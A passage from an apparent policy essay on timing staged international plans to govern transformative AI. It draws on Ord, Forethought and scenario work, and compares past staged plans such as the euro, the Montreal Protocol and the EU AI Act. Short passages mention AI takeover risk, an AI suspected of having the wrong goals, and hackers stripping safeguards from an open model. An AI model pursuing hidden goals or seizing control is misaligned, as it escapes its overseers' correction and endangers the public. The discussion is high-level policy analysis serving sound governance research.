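But different states and companies might be involved. Ord points out that 2035 falls in the American presidential term after next, that a financial crash might have removed some of today's leading AI companies, and that China will have had 13 years since the first American export controls to develop its own chips. If inspectors had relied on a few factories supplying nearly all AI chips, they would then need access to Chinese factories as well. The technology could also have changed completely. Nine years before Ord wrote, there were no large language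 models and no transformers, the design they run on. A treaty drafted in 2028 might set detailed inspection rules for systems that nobody builds by 2035.

In the 2045 world, all three milestones are at least ten years early, and the harms of acting too soon build up. The most direct harm is needless restriction. If the authority capped the power of AI models in 2035, doctors and scientists would go without better ones for a decade, and nobody would be safer. The cap might even make people less safe, since Forethought tentatively expects wide use of moderately capable AI to leave governments better prepared for what follows.

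Officials would also lose credibility. Ord warns that when somebody names a year for transformative AI, most people treat it as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened. He expects some of this in 2027, because so many news outlets presented *AI 2027* as a firm prediction. A government that had paid for inspections since 2031 because it thought danger was imminent would struggle to defend them in 2040, and might have trouble persuading people when the danger finally came.

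CFG's *The future of AI*, a set of scenarios from a European think tank, illustrates how rules could miss their target if AI progress slows. In its Plateau scenario, developers run out of good training data and AI stalls by late 2026. Companies then turn to making models smaller, until capable ones run on phones and laptops. METR's measurements suggest that the stall has not happened, but the same shift could follow a stall in, say, 2030. Inspectors trained to visit the largest data centres would then be looking in the wrong places.

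In one version of Plateau, a company gambles on one last enormous training run and succeeds. Policymakers treat this as an isolated success. Within months a rival releases a comparable model for anyone to download, hackers strip out its safeguards, and governments hurriedly ban the open publication of large models after the damage has begun. Inspectors whom governments had kept on through the years of slow progress would then be valuable, so early controls may be less wasteful than they look.

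Mowshowitz argues that a plan made now is bad if it assumes nothing crucial will happen in 2027, or if it fails when the crucial events come later. The example phase would cope reasonably well with later events but badly with crucial events in 2027.

### Could a century of progress fit into a decade?

In the model so far, the arrival of dangerous AI is a single event. But in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought argue that AI could drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade, and they expect governments to face many new technologies in quick succession.

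Their argument concerns the total research that people and AI do. Human research effort grows by a few per cent a year. AI's grows many times faster, as developers add chips and improve algorithms, but it starts from such a low level that at first it makes little difference to the total. Once AI does as much research as people, the total grows at close to AI's rate.

If everything from 1925 to 2025 happened in ten years, the Manhattan Project would take about four months. Diplomats who spent two years negotiating a treaty would sign it after 20 years' worth of technical change at the usual pace. At that speed, a stabilisation phase from 2026 to 2035 would be much too long for one set of rules.

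One objection is that research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. If the rate of progress rose only with the square root of research effort, a tenfold speed-up would take a hundred times the effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for diminishing returns but think AI would grow fast enough to overcome them. That is plausible if the growth continues for several years, which depends on supplies of chips and electricity.

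Physical work looks like a bigger obstacle. Patients take months to respond to a drug, and companies take years to build a factory. If AI did all the thinking instantly but a fifth of research time could not be shortened, progress could speed up at most fivefold. A tenfold speedup would require that share to be a tenth or less. It may already be that low in software, but it almost certainly isn't in medicine.

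The evidence from Anthropic gives the claim only limited support. METR estimated that the pace of one company's AI progress had doubled on tasks whose answers are easy to check. In its scenarios, CFG counted AI research as automated only if AI could speed up the whole process at least threefold. A century of progress in a decade would require a tenfold speed-up across technology in general.

But governments would have a problem even if the claim were only partly true. At a fivefold speed-up, the ten-year phase would contain about 50 years of normal progress. The technologies that face the fewest physical delays, such as tools for hacking and persuasion, are also among those that governments would most want to control.

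### Which world deserves the most effort?

Forethought suggests that a planner who can't prepare fully for every world should consider both how likely each world is and her *leverage* in it, which is the difference her effort would make if that world came about. A world with a 20 per cent chance could deserve more work than one with a 40 per cent chance if work there did three times as much good.

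People often argue that leverage is greatest if AI arrives soon, since few people are working on the problem and the risk is high. Forethought accepts both points but adds that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future that follows is good. Two of its researchers separately estimated how good that future would be by multiplying four probabilities: that a tiny group does not seize power, that no other catastrophe happens, that people with good enough values are in charge, and that those people don't later settle on bad ideas or fail to bargain with each other.

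| Value of the future if people avoid an AI takeover (1 = best) | Automation by 2027 | By 2035 | By 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate by the first researcher | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Estimate by the second researcher | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

The two differ by a factor of three to five on every value, but both rank 2035 highest, by about 30 to 50 per cent over 2027. The ranking follows from two fears. If AI arrives very soon, a small group is more likely to seize power. If it arrives late, China is more likely to lead, and both researchers expect an authoritarian government to produce a worse future. (The first researcher's published probabilities for 2045 actually multiply to about 0.16, which narrows the gap with 2035 without changing the order.)

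A project that would cut the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 world would have to cut it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 world to do as much good. Forethought thinks that researchers and policymakers who already know the subject can probably achieve this larger cut, because their skills are scarce and they can start immediately. It thinks funders probably can't, because they would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully in a year, and that they should focus on dates nearer 2035. For work that aims to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing coups, Forethought tentatively favours 2045, since humanity is more likely to avoid a takeover if it has longer to prepare.

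Forethought calls the note rough and says it might have ranked the 2027 world highest if it had made the estimates on another day. The numbers are also a poor basis for a shared plan. Chinese officials would probably not agree that the future gets worse as China's influence grows, and without China's signature the example plan has no verification system. The distinction between probability and leverage still holds despite these problems, and governments can apply it with their own numbers.

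Uncertainty about the pace of AI is a reason to do the urgent work of the 2026–2035 stabilisation period sooner, without abandoning the slow work. People who can negotiate or build verification now should prepare for transformative AI arriving early. But some projects that pay off only if it arrives later also have to start early, such as training inspectors or founding a new field of research. Ord once decided against writing another book because he thought transformative AI was too close for it to matter. He now considers that argument weaker, since a book takes about five years to have an effect and he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. On those odds, a verification system that also takes five years would have about a four-in-five chance of being ready before transformative AI arrives, if work on it started now.

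## How have earlier staged plans turned out?

Eleven European countries adopted a single currency on 1 January 1999, the latest date their treaty allowed. The United States destroyed its last declared chemical weapon in July 2023, 16 years after the first deadline. A 1988 plan to abolish nuclear weapons by 2010 never began. All three plans had stages and dates, so stages and dates can't explain the different outcomes. The outcomes depended more on who stood to gain from delay and on whether anyone could change the plan without renegotiating all of it.

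### European monetary union

Europe's first attempt at a currency union failed. In 1971 the governments of the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union (EU), committed to a plan that a group under Luxembourg's prime minister, Pierre Werner, had drawn up the year before. They hoped to finish by 1980. According to the Committee for the Study of Economic and Monetary Union's *Report on economic and monetary union in the European Community* (1989), the effort had lost momentum by the mid-1970s because governments responded differently to that decade's economic shocks. A second scheme, the European Monetary System, steadied exchange rates from 1979 but never reached its planned second stage.

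A committee led by Jacques Delors, the president of the European Commission, wrote the 1989 report. Enderlein and Rubio (2014) note in *25 Years After the Delors Report* that the committee included all 12 of the Community's central bank governors and approved the report unanimously. The committee proposed three stages. In the first, governments would coordinate their economic policies, complete the single market and agree a new treaty. In the second, they would set up a shared system of central banks. In the third, they would fix their exchange rates permanently and then replace their currencies with a single one.

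The committee gave a date only for the first stage, which was to start by 1 July 1990. It advised against deadlines for the other two, because nobody could define the conditions for moving to the next stage precisely in advance or foresee when Europe would meet them.

Yet the same report praised another deadline. In 1985 the Commission had proposed a single market by the end of 1992. By December 1988 half of the legislation was nearly complete, and businesses were already making decisions with 1992 in mind. The two deadlines differed because a single market consisted largely of laws, which governments could pass by a given date if they wanted to, while a currency union also needed inflation and budget deficits to fall, which no vote could guarantee.

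Governments started the first stage on time, but then overruled the committee on deadlines. The treaty they agreed at Maastricht in 1991, reproduced by CVCE, a research centre in Luxembourg, gave their leaders until the end of 1996 to decide whether a majority of member states met the conditions for a single currency. If so, they could choose a starting date, which could be as early as 1997 according to the Bank of England's *The Maastricht Agreement on Economic and Monetary Union*. If they had chosen no date by the end of 1997, the final stage would begin on 1 January 1999 anyway.

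The early start did not happen because a majority of states failed to qualify. Each state needed low inflation, a small enough budget deficit and limited debt, among other things. A record of Ireland's parliament, the Oireachtas (1995), shows that only Ireland and Luxembourg passed the deficit test in 1994. Two years later, 12 of the 15 member states still had an excessive deficit, according to the Council decision reproduced in the legal database Lexaris.

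While the union needed a majority, a country that missed the targets could help to hold everyone back, but under the backstop it would exclude only itself from 1999. A British minister explained in Hansard (1993) that every state except Britain and Denmark would have to join on that date, but only if it met the conditions. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 3 May 1998* (1998) admitted 11 states.

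They did so partly by reading the conditions generously. Belgium and Italy each owed more than a year's national income, about twice the treaty's guideline, but got in because the Council judged their debts were falling fast enough. When a date is fixed and a condition leaves room for judgement, people under pressure tend to relax the condition. The Delors committee had warned that a monetary union without enough economic convergence was unlikely to last and could do damage. The euro has lasted, but the debt crisis that began in 2010 did a great deal of damage, and economists still disagree about how much of it to blame on the way the union began.

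### The ozone treaty

The parties to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, have repeatedly brought their deadlines forward. The treaty's first target was chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. The parties changed the schedule for developed countries twice in five years.

| Agreed | Target for CFCs in developed countries |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Halve consumption by about 1999 |
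| London, 1990 | End it by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Cut it by 75 per cent by 1994 and end it by 1996 |

The treaty was designed to allow these changes. Panels of scientists and engineers regularly assess the state of the ozone layer and of the alternatives to the chemicals that harm it. UNEP's *Adjustments agreed in 1990 in London* (1990) and *Adjustments agreed in 1992 in Copenhagen* (1992) both cite those assessments as the basis for the new dates.

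The parties can also make some changes faster than others. If a chemical is already on the treaty's list, they can *adjust* its schedule, and about six months after official notice the new dates bind every country that has accepted controls on that chemical. To add a chemical, they must *amend* the treaty, and an amendment binds only the countries that ratify it. UNEP's *Amendments* lists five, the latest agreed at Kigali in 2016. A government that accepted the treaty in 1987 therefore also accepted that others could bring its deadlines forward. This was a large commitment, and the mild first cuts probably made it easier to accept.

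The treaty's schedule for phasing out hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) is the closest of these cases to a successful thirty-year staged plan. Many companies replaced CFCs with HCFCs, which do less harm to the ozone layer but still damage it. At Copenhagen in 1992, the parties agreed to cap HCFCs in 1996 and cut them in steps to zero in 2030. The *Summary of Revisions to the Montreal Protocol* lists cuts of 35 per cent by 2004, 65 per cent by 2010, 90 per cent by 2015 and 99.5 per cent by 2020. The schedule extended 38 years ahead, and in 2007, according to *Amendments to the Montreal Protocol*, the parties made it stricter for both developed and developing countries.

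The planners had several advantages. Officials could measure each chemical in tonnes, and only a limited number of factories made it. The companies with the most to lose from a ban could also gain from it by selling substitutes. The Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* adds that members restricted trade in CFCs with non-members, to stop factories moving to countries outside the treaty, and gave developing countries extra time and a fund to pay for the change.

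It is harder to tell whether the deadlines depended on the substitutes or prompted companies to develop them. A company has little reason to pay for developing a replacement for a profitable gas until it expects a ban. Once it has a replacement, it has good reason to want the ban sooner. The main effect of the mild 1987 schedule may have been to start this process.

### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, required its members to destroy any chemical weapons they owned within ten years, in four phases. They had to destroy 1 per cent of their most dangerous weapons within three years, 20 per cent within five, 45 per cent within seven and the rest by April 2007. The treaty allowed extensions, but none beyond April 2012.

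The two largest owners, Russia and the United States, missed both dates. Russia finished in 2017. The United States finished on 7 July 2023, when workers at a plant in Kentucky destroyed a final rocket filled with the nerve agent sarin. Israel National News (2023) reports that this met the country's latest commitment, to finish by 30 September 2023, but it was 16 years after its first deadline.

Nobody disputed what had to be done, and inspectors could count progress weapon by weapon. The delay came mainly from the difficulty of the work. VOA, the US government's broadcaster, calls it "a complicated technological challenge that took more than 30 years", a period that includes work before the treaty. Crews had to dismantle ageing, poison-filled munitions without killing themselves or people living near the depots, and those residents fought plans to burn the contents. Ten years was too short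 for this work, and a stricter treaty would not have made the rockets safer to open.

The other members could be patient because the US gained nothing by being late. Its stockpile was old, it had given up any plan to use the weapons, and international inspectors were watching their destruction. A rival would have reacted differently to a state that missed the deadline while making new weapons.

The OPCW (2023), which enforces the convention, has verified the destruction of every stockpile that members declared. It cannot be as certain about undeclared stockpiles, and SpaceWar notes that some states are believed to keep secret reserves. It is much easier for inspectors to show that a state destroyed what it declared than to show that it declared everything.

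### Nuclear disarmament by 2010

Rajiv Gandhi, India's prime minister, presented his plan to the UN General Assembly on 9 June 1988. Its first demand was for "a binding commitment by all nations to eliminating nuclear weapons, in stages", by 2010 at the latest, as quoted by the Informal Group on RGAP 88 (2011), an Indian group that re-examined the plan. The US and the Soviet Union would halve their long-range arsenals in the first stage, to 1994. The other nuclear powers would join them in the second, to 2000, and all of them would disarm completely in the third.

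Hardly any government took up the plan. CNDP's *Tackling the U.S.-North Korea Standoff*, an article from an Indian disarmament coalition, says that people derided it as utopian, and cites the political scientist George Perkovich's view that the proposals were too lofty to affect the existing nuclear powers. In *Towards a Nuclear-Weapons-Free and Non-violent World Order*, Aiyar writes that Gandhi's own party still called the plan its "sheet anchor" after India tested nuclear weapons in 1998. In August 2010, four months before the target date, India's foreign minister told parliament that the government would raise the plan at the UN that autumn (Zee News, 2010).

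Under the plan, each nuclear power would give up a weapon it believed kept it safe, on the promise that its rivals would do the same. A state that disarmed on schedule would be in danger if another cheated or fell behind. Gandhi required every nuclear power to take part, which was fair but meant that one refusal could stop the plan. Setting a deadline does not solve this problem and may make governments more reluctant to sign.

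Part of the first stage did happen, in a way. The US and the Soviet Union signed the START agreement in 1991 and cut their long-range weapons substantially, but they had begun negotiating years before Gandhi's speech. Judging the plan only by comparing its milestones with later events would give it credit for a treaty it probably had little to do with.

### The semiconductor roadmap

For more than two decades, the chip industry used a shared roadmap to plan 15 years ahead without requiring commitments from anyone. The roadmap gave suppliers a common target. A new generation of chips needs new machines, chemicals and test equipment from different companies at the same time, and a factory can't use any of it until all of it arrives. Before 1992, according to 3D InCites' *RIP ITRS v1.0 (1992-2015)* (2015), each supplier listened to its own customers and cared little whether its products worked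 with those of other suppliers.

Hundreds of engineers and scientists from companies, universities and government wrote the American version, which grew into the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS). The National Academies' *International Technology Roadmaps* describes an early edition that projected chip technology to 2007, with a separate roadmap for each major technology the industry would need. New editions came out every year or two. Later ones coloured a table cell red if nobody yet knew how to manufacture what it specified, so suppliers and universities could use the red cells as a list of problems to work on.

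The National Research Council's *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination* (2009) shows that chips, especially memory chips and microprocessors, improved faster in the late 1990s. This could be because coordination helped or, more simply, because demand for computers was booming and chip makers were competing fiercely to meet it.

The roadmap ended because the industry had changed. Lobner notes that the last edition, which looked ahead to 2030, was released by the industry in July 2016. The IEEE, an engineers' association, had begun a successor that May, the *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems*. The new roadmap's chairman, Paolo Gargini, told Semiconductor Digest's *New roadmap, new strategy* that the electronics industry had evolved well beyond the needs of the semiconductor industry. In the 1990s, chip makers could plan around making transistors smaller and expect that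 someone would find a use for them. By 2016, the companies that designed phones and data centres increasingly decided what chips should do, and smaller transistors were only one way to meet their requirements.

The roadmap stopped 14 years short of its last horizon, but that doesn't make it a failure, because its users benefited from each edition within a few years by using it to decide what to develop next. It was more useful than any of the treaties. It also faced the easiest political problem, because suppliers wanted to be ready on time and lost sales if they weren't.

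### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act is the only completed law or treaty here that governs AI, and AI has already forced two large changes to it. The European Commission proposed the law in April 2021 as a set of rules about uses of AI, with the strictest for "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants or running a safety device. The proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks. Lawmakers were still negotiating when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and they added a chapter on such models to the final law.

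The timing was lucky. If the Commission had started two years earlier, the EU might have finished a law that didn't address the technology attracting the most attention.

The Act entered into force in August 2024 and staggered its duties over the next three years. A summary by the law firm William Fry, *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025), lists the original dates beside the changes the Commission later proposed. The dates below are those in the final law.

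| Duties | Original date | Date after the 2026 change |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Rules for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The high-risk rules were delayed because the standards bodies were late with the technical standards companies were supposed to follow, and many of the national authorities that would enforce the rules were late too. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives these reasons for the delay and adds that keeping the original date risked a significant increase in costs. Kaza's town had the same problem, since its housing rules depended on a sewer that somebody else owned, but the EU had set a date for its rules instead of waiting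 until the standards and authorities were ready.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to fix that by making the start date of the high-risk rules conditional. CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* explains that the rules would apply 6 or 12 months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were available, or by set backstop dates at the latest. Parliament and the member states dropped the condition and kept the backstop dates. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) describes the result as a fixed timeline.

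Companies now know exactly when the duties begin, which they would not have known under the Commission's version. The drawback of fixed dates depends on when the standards are ready. Morrison Foerster's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* reported that the full set of standards might not be ready before December 2026. If the Commission had confirmed them that month, its version would have brought in the stand-alone rules in June 2027, about six months before their fixed date, and the product rules in December 2027, about eight months before theirs. If the standards are late again, companies will face rules they don't know how to follow, or lawmakers will have to postpone a second time.

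The law that first delayed the stand-alone rules came into force on 27 July 2026, only six days before they would have applied. A company that had spent money to comply by the original date was worse off than one that had bet on a delay, and other companies will have noticed.

Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) points out that lawmakers did not change the duties on general-purpose models. These duties were the newest part of the law and were written in a hurry, but they kept to their timetable better than the high-risk rules, which lawmakers had planned since 2021. One likely reason is that they depended on fewer people. The Commission supervises general-purpose models itself and could rely on a code of practice, while the high-risk rules needed finished standards and a working authority in each of 27 countries.

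The same amending law also bans AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or images of child abuse. Lawmakers cited the spread of these systems since 2024 as a reason. They had underestimated this danger, and within two years they had added rules for it while postponing rules for dangers they had foreseen.

### Two plans that end in 2030

In 2015, all UN members adopted the Sustainable Development Goals, which have 169 targets on matters such as hunger, schooling and clean water, most of them to be met by 2030. The United Nations' *SDGs Report Key Messages 2026* (2026) finds that 36 per cent of the 139 targets with enough data are on track or making moderate progress. IISD's *Secretary-General's SDG Progress Report Urges Building on Proven Successes* (2026) adds that progress on 49 per cent is marginal and that the remaining 15 per cent are worse than in 2015.

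WAME's *Publication of the Sustainable Development Report 2026* (2026) reports a separate estimate that the world will meet only 16 per cent of the targets by the deadline. The two figures are compatible, since the world can make moderate progress on a target and still miss it. Statisticians measure these goals in great detail, but no government is answerable for a global target or penalised when the world misses one. Governments have improved many people's lives since 2015, though nobody knows how much of that improvement they would have achieved without the goals.

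In July 2017 China published an AI plan with phases ending in 2020, 2025 and 2030. The plan aims to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The Diplomat's *China Vows to Become an Artificial Intelligence World Leader* (2017) and Caixin Global's *China Outlines Ambitions to Become World Leader in AI by 2025* (2017) give its targets for the size of the "core" AI industry.

| Year | Target for core AI industry (billion yuan) | Implied growth per year since the previous row |
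|---|---|---|
| 2017 (an outside estimate) | 15 | |
| 2020 | 150 | 115% |
| 2025 | 400 | 22% |
| 2030 | 1,000 | 20% |

The planners' targets were also a forecast that most of the acceleration would come in the first three years, with steadier growth afterwards. That forecast is hard to assess. Caixin Global points out that the plan gave no figure for 2017, so the starting point comes from a research firm, and officials can change the result by changing which companies count as "core". The 2025 target of a "major breakthrough" in AI theory is too vague to count as a milestone.

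China's government controls more of what its plan depends on than the UN does, because it can direct money and officials without anyone else's approval. That probably makes the plan more useful for coordination, whether or not it meets its numerical targets. But the planners could not foresee what the technology would be. Researchers at Google had introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, only a month before the plan was published.

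### The cases side by side

| Plan | Horizon as first set | Measurable quantity | Who had to agree | Known technical path | How the plan could change | Consequence of delay | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monetary union | None in 1989; about 7 years in the 1991 treaty | Deficits, debt, inflation | 12 states, later 15 | Mostly | New treaty; leaders could start early | Late states stay out | On time, with generous entry tests |
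| Montreal Protocol | About 12 years; 38 for HCFCs | Tonnes of each chemical | Dozens of states, later nearly all | Partly at first, then yes | Regular adjustments without ratification | More ozone damage; trade limits for outsiders | CFC phase-out brought forward; HCFC cuts run to 2030 |
| Chemical weapons | 10 years | Weapons and tonnes of agent | Each owner, for its own stockpile | Yes, but slow and dangerous | Extensions | Embarrassment and cost | 16 years late; all declared stocks destroyed |
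| Gandhi's plan | 22 years | Warheads | Every nuclear power, then every state | Yes, for dismantling | None in force | None | Never began |
| Chip roadmap | 15 years, renewed | Size and performance of chips | Nobody; companies chose | Only for the early years | New editions | Lost sales | Used for over 20 years, then replaced |
| EU AI Act | 3 years | Partly: standards and authorities in place | EU Parliament and member states | Standards unfinished | New legislation | Later protection; companies save effort | Some duties on time, high-risk rules delayed |
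| Development goals | 15 years | Over 200 statistics | All UN members | For many targets | Yearly reviews | None for any one state | Most targets off track |
| China's AI plan | 13 years | Industry output | One government | No | Government decision | Lost prestige | Unfinished |

Only the HCFC schedule and Gandhi's plan extended more than 20 years ahead when first written. Most of the evidence for judging a thirty-year plan therefore comes from plans half as long.

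### How much can eight cases prove?

These eight plans are a small sample, and they are all plans that people remember. Gandhi's plan represents those that nobody adopted. That may be the most common outcome, but most such plans leave no trace. Including them all would make staged plans look much worse.

Even when people met a deadline, it may have had nothing to do with their success. European leaders had strong political reasons to want a shared currency in the 1990s, and CVCE's *The first stage of Economic and Monetary Union* mentions favourable economic conditions when the first stage was agreed. The evidence here can't settle whether, without the deadline, they would have created the euro at about the same time or argued about readiness until a recession ended the project, as happened in the 1970s.

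We can learn more from comparisons within a single case, because more stays the same. Europe's governments sought the same union under Werner's plan and the Maastricht treaty, but only the treaty made the start automatic by law. However, the 1970s also brought an oil shock and the collapse of the global fixed exchange rate system, so the comparison is still weak evidence that the automatic start made the difference. In the AI Act, the same lawmakers set start dates for two sets of rules, and the set that depended on fewer other bodies being ready started on time.

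A measurable target isn't enough to keep a staged plan on schedule. Inspectors counted chemical weapons precisely for 16 years past the deadline for destroying them, and every summer statisticians track the world's failure to meet the development goals. Measurement shows when a plan is late, but people still have to care about the delay.

Being able to revise a plan is not enough either, because governments have used that power both to bring dates forward and to delay them. The direction seems to have depended on what the affected companies wanted. Chemical companies with substitutes to sell could accept earlier bans on CFCs, and some profited from them. Companies under the AI Act wanted more time, and no equally powerful industry wanted the high-risk rules sooner. A government that adds a review clause to a plan should therefore ask whether the people at the review will push for earlier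 or later dates.

### Which of these features does AI share?

AI resembles the ozone case in one way, because inspectors could count its main physical input, advanced chips. But like the chemical weapons inspectors, they could verify only what states declared or somebody found. The danger from a few hidden sarin shells is terrible but doesn't grow, whereas the owners of hidden chips could use them to build better AI.

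The example plan's technical path is much less clear. People already knew how to dismantle a warhead, and chemists had some idea of how to replace CFCs. The example plan needs equipment that can check what a data centre is doing without exposing its secrets, and rules for AI systems that don't exist yet. Under the chip roadmap's colour scheme, parts of the 2031 verification system and all of the two later phases would be red.

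With AI, those who would have to act also gain more from delay. A state that puts off inspections for two years while its companies pull ahead may gain a permanent advantage, so its rivals will not be as patient as the chemical weapons treaty's members were with the US. In this respect AI resembles Gandhi's problem more than any of the others. But a government that fears losing control of its own AI has a reason to slow down that doesn't depend on trusting anyone, as governments did when they acted to save the ozone layer. Whether AI turns out to be more like Gandhi's case or the ozone case will depend on how many governments believe in that danger.

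Unlike the makers of CFCs, AI companies have no obvious substitute to sell, and they expect the most powerful systems to earn the most. Perhaps governments could encourage a substitute, such as AI systems that are very good at narrow tasks and easy to inspect. If companies could earn nearly as much from those, they would object less to limits on the most powerful systems.

AI changes faster than the problems any of the treaties addressed. The dangers of CFCs and sarin changed little from year to year, so a five-year-old schedule still addressed the right problem. The chip roadmap and the AI Act, the two cases that dealt with fast-moving technology, both needed substantial rewriting every few years. Chip companies could do that easily because nobody had to ratify a new edition. The EU, which is quick for an international body, needed eight months to pass a law that mainly moved some dates.

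The example plan has no procedure for changing its dates. If its reporting treaty included an adjustment clause like the Montreal Protocol's, members could bring verification forward from 2031 without ratifying a new text, but only once the treaty existed at the end of 2028. The ozone negotiators first signed an agreement that only halved CFCs, and within three years they had replaced that cut with a full ban. A reporting treaty with weak duties and a strong adjustment clause, signed in 2027, could be more useful than a better treaty signed in 2028.

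## What are the arguments for and against fixing dates decades ahead?

People may not prepare for a deadline that a government can easily move, but a government that can't move a deadline at all may be stuck with a bad one. Eight past plans are too few to show which problem is worse, so planners also have to rely on general arguments. Most of these arguments are older than modern AI, and several are about long plans or central control rather than fixed dates in particular.

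### Deadlines that governments can't move

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that a government can do worse by making the best decision at every moment than by following a rule. The best policy to announce in advance is often not the best one to carry out when the time comes, a problem economists call *time inconsistency*.

One of their examples is a flood plain where it would be better if nobody lived. The government can announce that it won't protect houses there, but everyone knows that once the houses exist, dams and levees will be worth their cost. So people build there, and the army's engineers then build the dams. People end up living on the flood plain even though the government acted sensibly at each step.

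Applied to deadlines, the argument runs:

1. Companies and states decide what to do now partly by guessing what governments will do later.
2. When a deadline arrives, a government that is free to choose will often find it best to allow more time.
3. Companies and states foresee this, so they prepare less.
4. They would prepare if they believed that the government could not move the deadline.
5. So a government does better with a deadline it can't move.

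Kydland and Prescott prove the underlying point with two periods. A government choosing its policy in the second period ignores any effect on the first, which is already over. A government choosing both policies at the start would also count this:

(effect of the later policy on what people do early) × (effect of what they do early on society)

The two governments choose the same later policy only if this product is zero, meaning that either people ignore future policy or their early behaviour makes no difference.

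Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government says it will close any large data centre that lacks inspection equipment at the end of 2031. The country would lose 1 unit if the owners fitted the equipment on time, 10 if the government closed the data centres, and 4 if it allowed two more years without inspections. If no owner met the deadline, the government would therefore extend it. The owners expect this, so they fit nothing and the country loses 4. If the government could not extend the deadline, the owners would fit the equipment and the country would lose only 1.

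But the equipment might not exist by 2031, just as the standards for the EU's AI Act were not ready on time. If the chance of that is *q*, the expected cost of an immovable deadline is 1 + 9*q*, which is less than 4 only if *q* is below one in three. So a binding date suits work that people know how to do but would rather put off, and is a poor choice for equipment that nobody has invented.

One can also object that an argument for rules is not necessarily an argument for fixed dates. Kydland and Prescott argue for rules in general, and in their model a rule can depend on events that everyone can observe. But they prefer simple rules, so that it is obvious when a government breaks them, and few conditions are as simple as a date.

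They also suggest making rules slow to change except in emergencies, for example by having new ones take effect two years after Congress passes them. But if the length of tasks AI can complete kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow about a hundredfold in those two years, and governments could plausibly declare an emergency most of the time. Also, nobody can bind the US or China the way Congress binds Americans, because either country could leave a treaty.

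### A date that everyone expects

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Such an answer is a *focal point*, which each person picks because they expect the others to pick it.

The argument for a shared date assumes that several states would restrict AI if their rivals did so at the same time, that many dates would suit them, and that one date stands out. If so, the end of 2030 would be a better choice than 17 March 2031, but only because it is more obvious.

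The states developing AI care which date they get, unlike two friends looking for each other. A country that is ahead wants to stop later than a country that is behind. Schelling would reply that focal points also help people who are bargaining, as long as each prefers some deal to none. Suppose China would accept any start date from 2028 to 2031, and the US any from 2030 to 2034. The two could argue for months about dates in 2030 and 2031, and a round date would let both settle without seeming to give in. If the US refused anything before 2032, no date would be acceptable to both. Gandhi's target of 2010 was also memorable, but the nuclear powers didn't want to disarm by any date.

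Focal points are much less useful for the later phases. States need to match each other's moves when they restrict AI, but they don't yet need to coordinate what they will do in 2055.

### Who answers for a missed deadline?

A fixed date lets everyone see a failure on the day it happens, which a promise to act "in due course" does not. This matters because outsiders can punish a failure only if they can identify it. But they may see the failure and do nothing, as other states largely did while the US was late in destroying its chemical weapons. A government can also meet a deadline in name only, for example by opening an AI authority on 31 December 2035 with a director but no inspectors.

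The people who made the promise may also be gone by the deadline. An American president who signed the example plan in 2027 would leave office in January 2029, almost seven years before the authority was due. Distant deadlines excuse inaction because the president gets the credit for the promise, later presidents are left with the burden of keeping it, and voters may think that someone is dealing with the problem.

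Planners usually reply that a long plan should have early milestones. In the example plan, the reporting treaty is due at the end of 2028, a deadline the president who signed the plan would have to meet. But the plan has no milestones for the 20 years after 2035, so no government in that period could miss one.

### Writing the plan out in full

A deadline also lets planners work backwards to see what must start now. Kokotajlo and his colleagues recommend going further and writing out the whole sequence as a story, which AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* calls *scenario scrutiny*. The planner tries to describe a plausible future in which the proposal makes the world better, asking at each step what happens next and whether everyone in the story is acting in their own interests. The case for this is that telling the story in order exposes gaps that an abstract plan hides,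 and that gaps are easier to fix on paper.

The team found one of its own gaps this way. It wanted the US and China to agree to a pause before either had AI that could code better than any human. While drafting, it realised that much of the technology for verifying such a pause did not exist. It added, earlier in the story, a crash programme to develop that technology, and changed its recommendations for the present.

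The method also tests whether a policy addresses the right problem. Many people propose making AI companies legally liable for the harm they cause. The AI Futures Project imagines an American company that suspects its most advanced AI has the wrong goals, while a Chinese rival is two months behind. It is hard to continue that story so that a liability law decides the outcome, although such a law might have prevented smaller harms earlier.

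The example plan has a similar gap. It sets a date for states to sign the treaty but gives them no reason to obey it. Suppose an AI system used by a country's armed forces causes a serious accident in 2030. Under the treaty, the government should tell its rivals, but doing so would reveal a military weakness, so it says nothing. No other government finds out, and the treaty appears to be working.

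None of this requires anyone to promise a date, but the story does need rough dates, since the missing technology was a problem only because the pause came so soon. Overconfidence is a bigger worry. The AI Futures Project warns that people judge an event more likely once they can easily imagine it, and that a story has to follow one path, even one its writer considers unlikely.

The Government Office for Science wrote five scenarios to avoid relying on one path, and all five leave out new British government policy. Officials who test a policy against them still have to work out how companies and other states would react to it, and those reactions matter most for an agreement between rivals.

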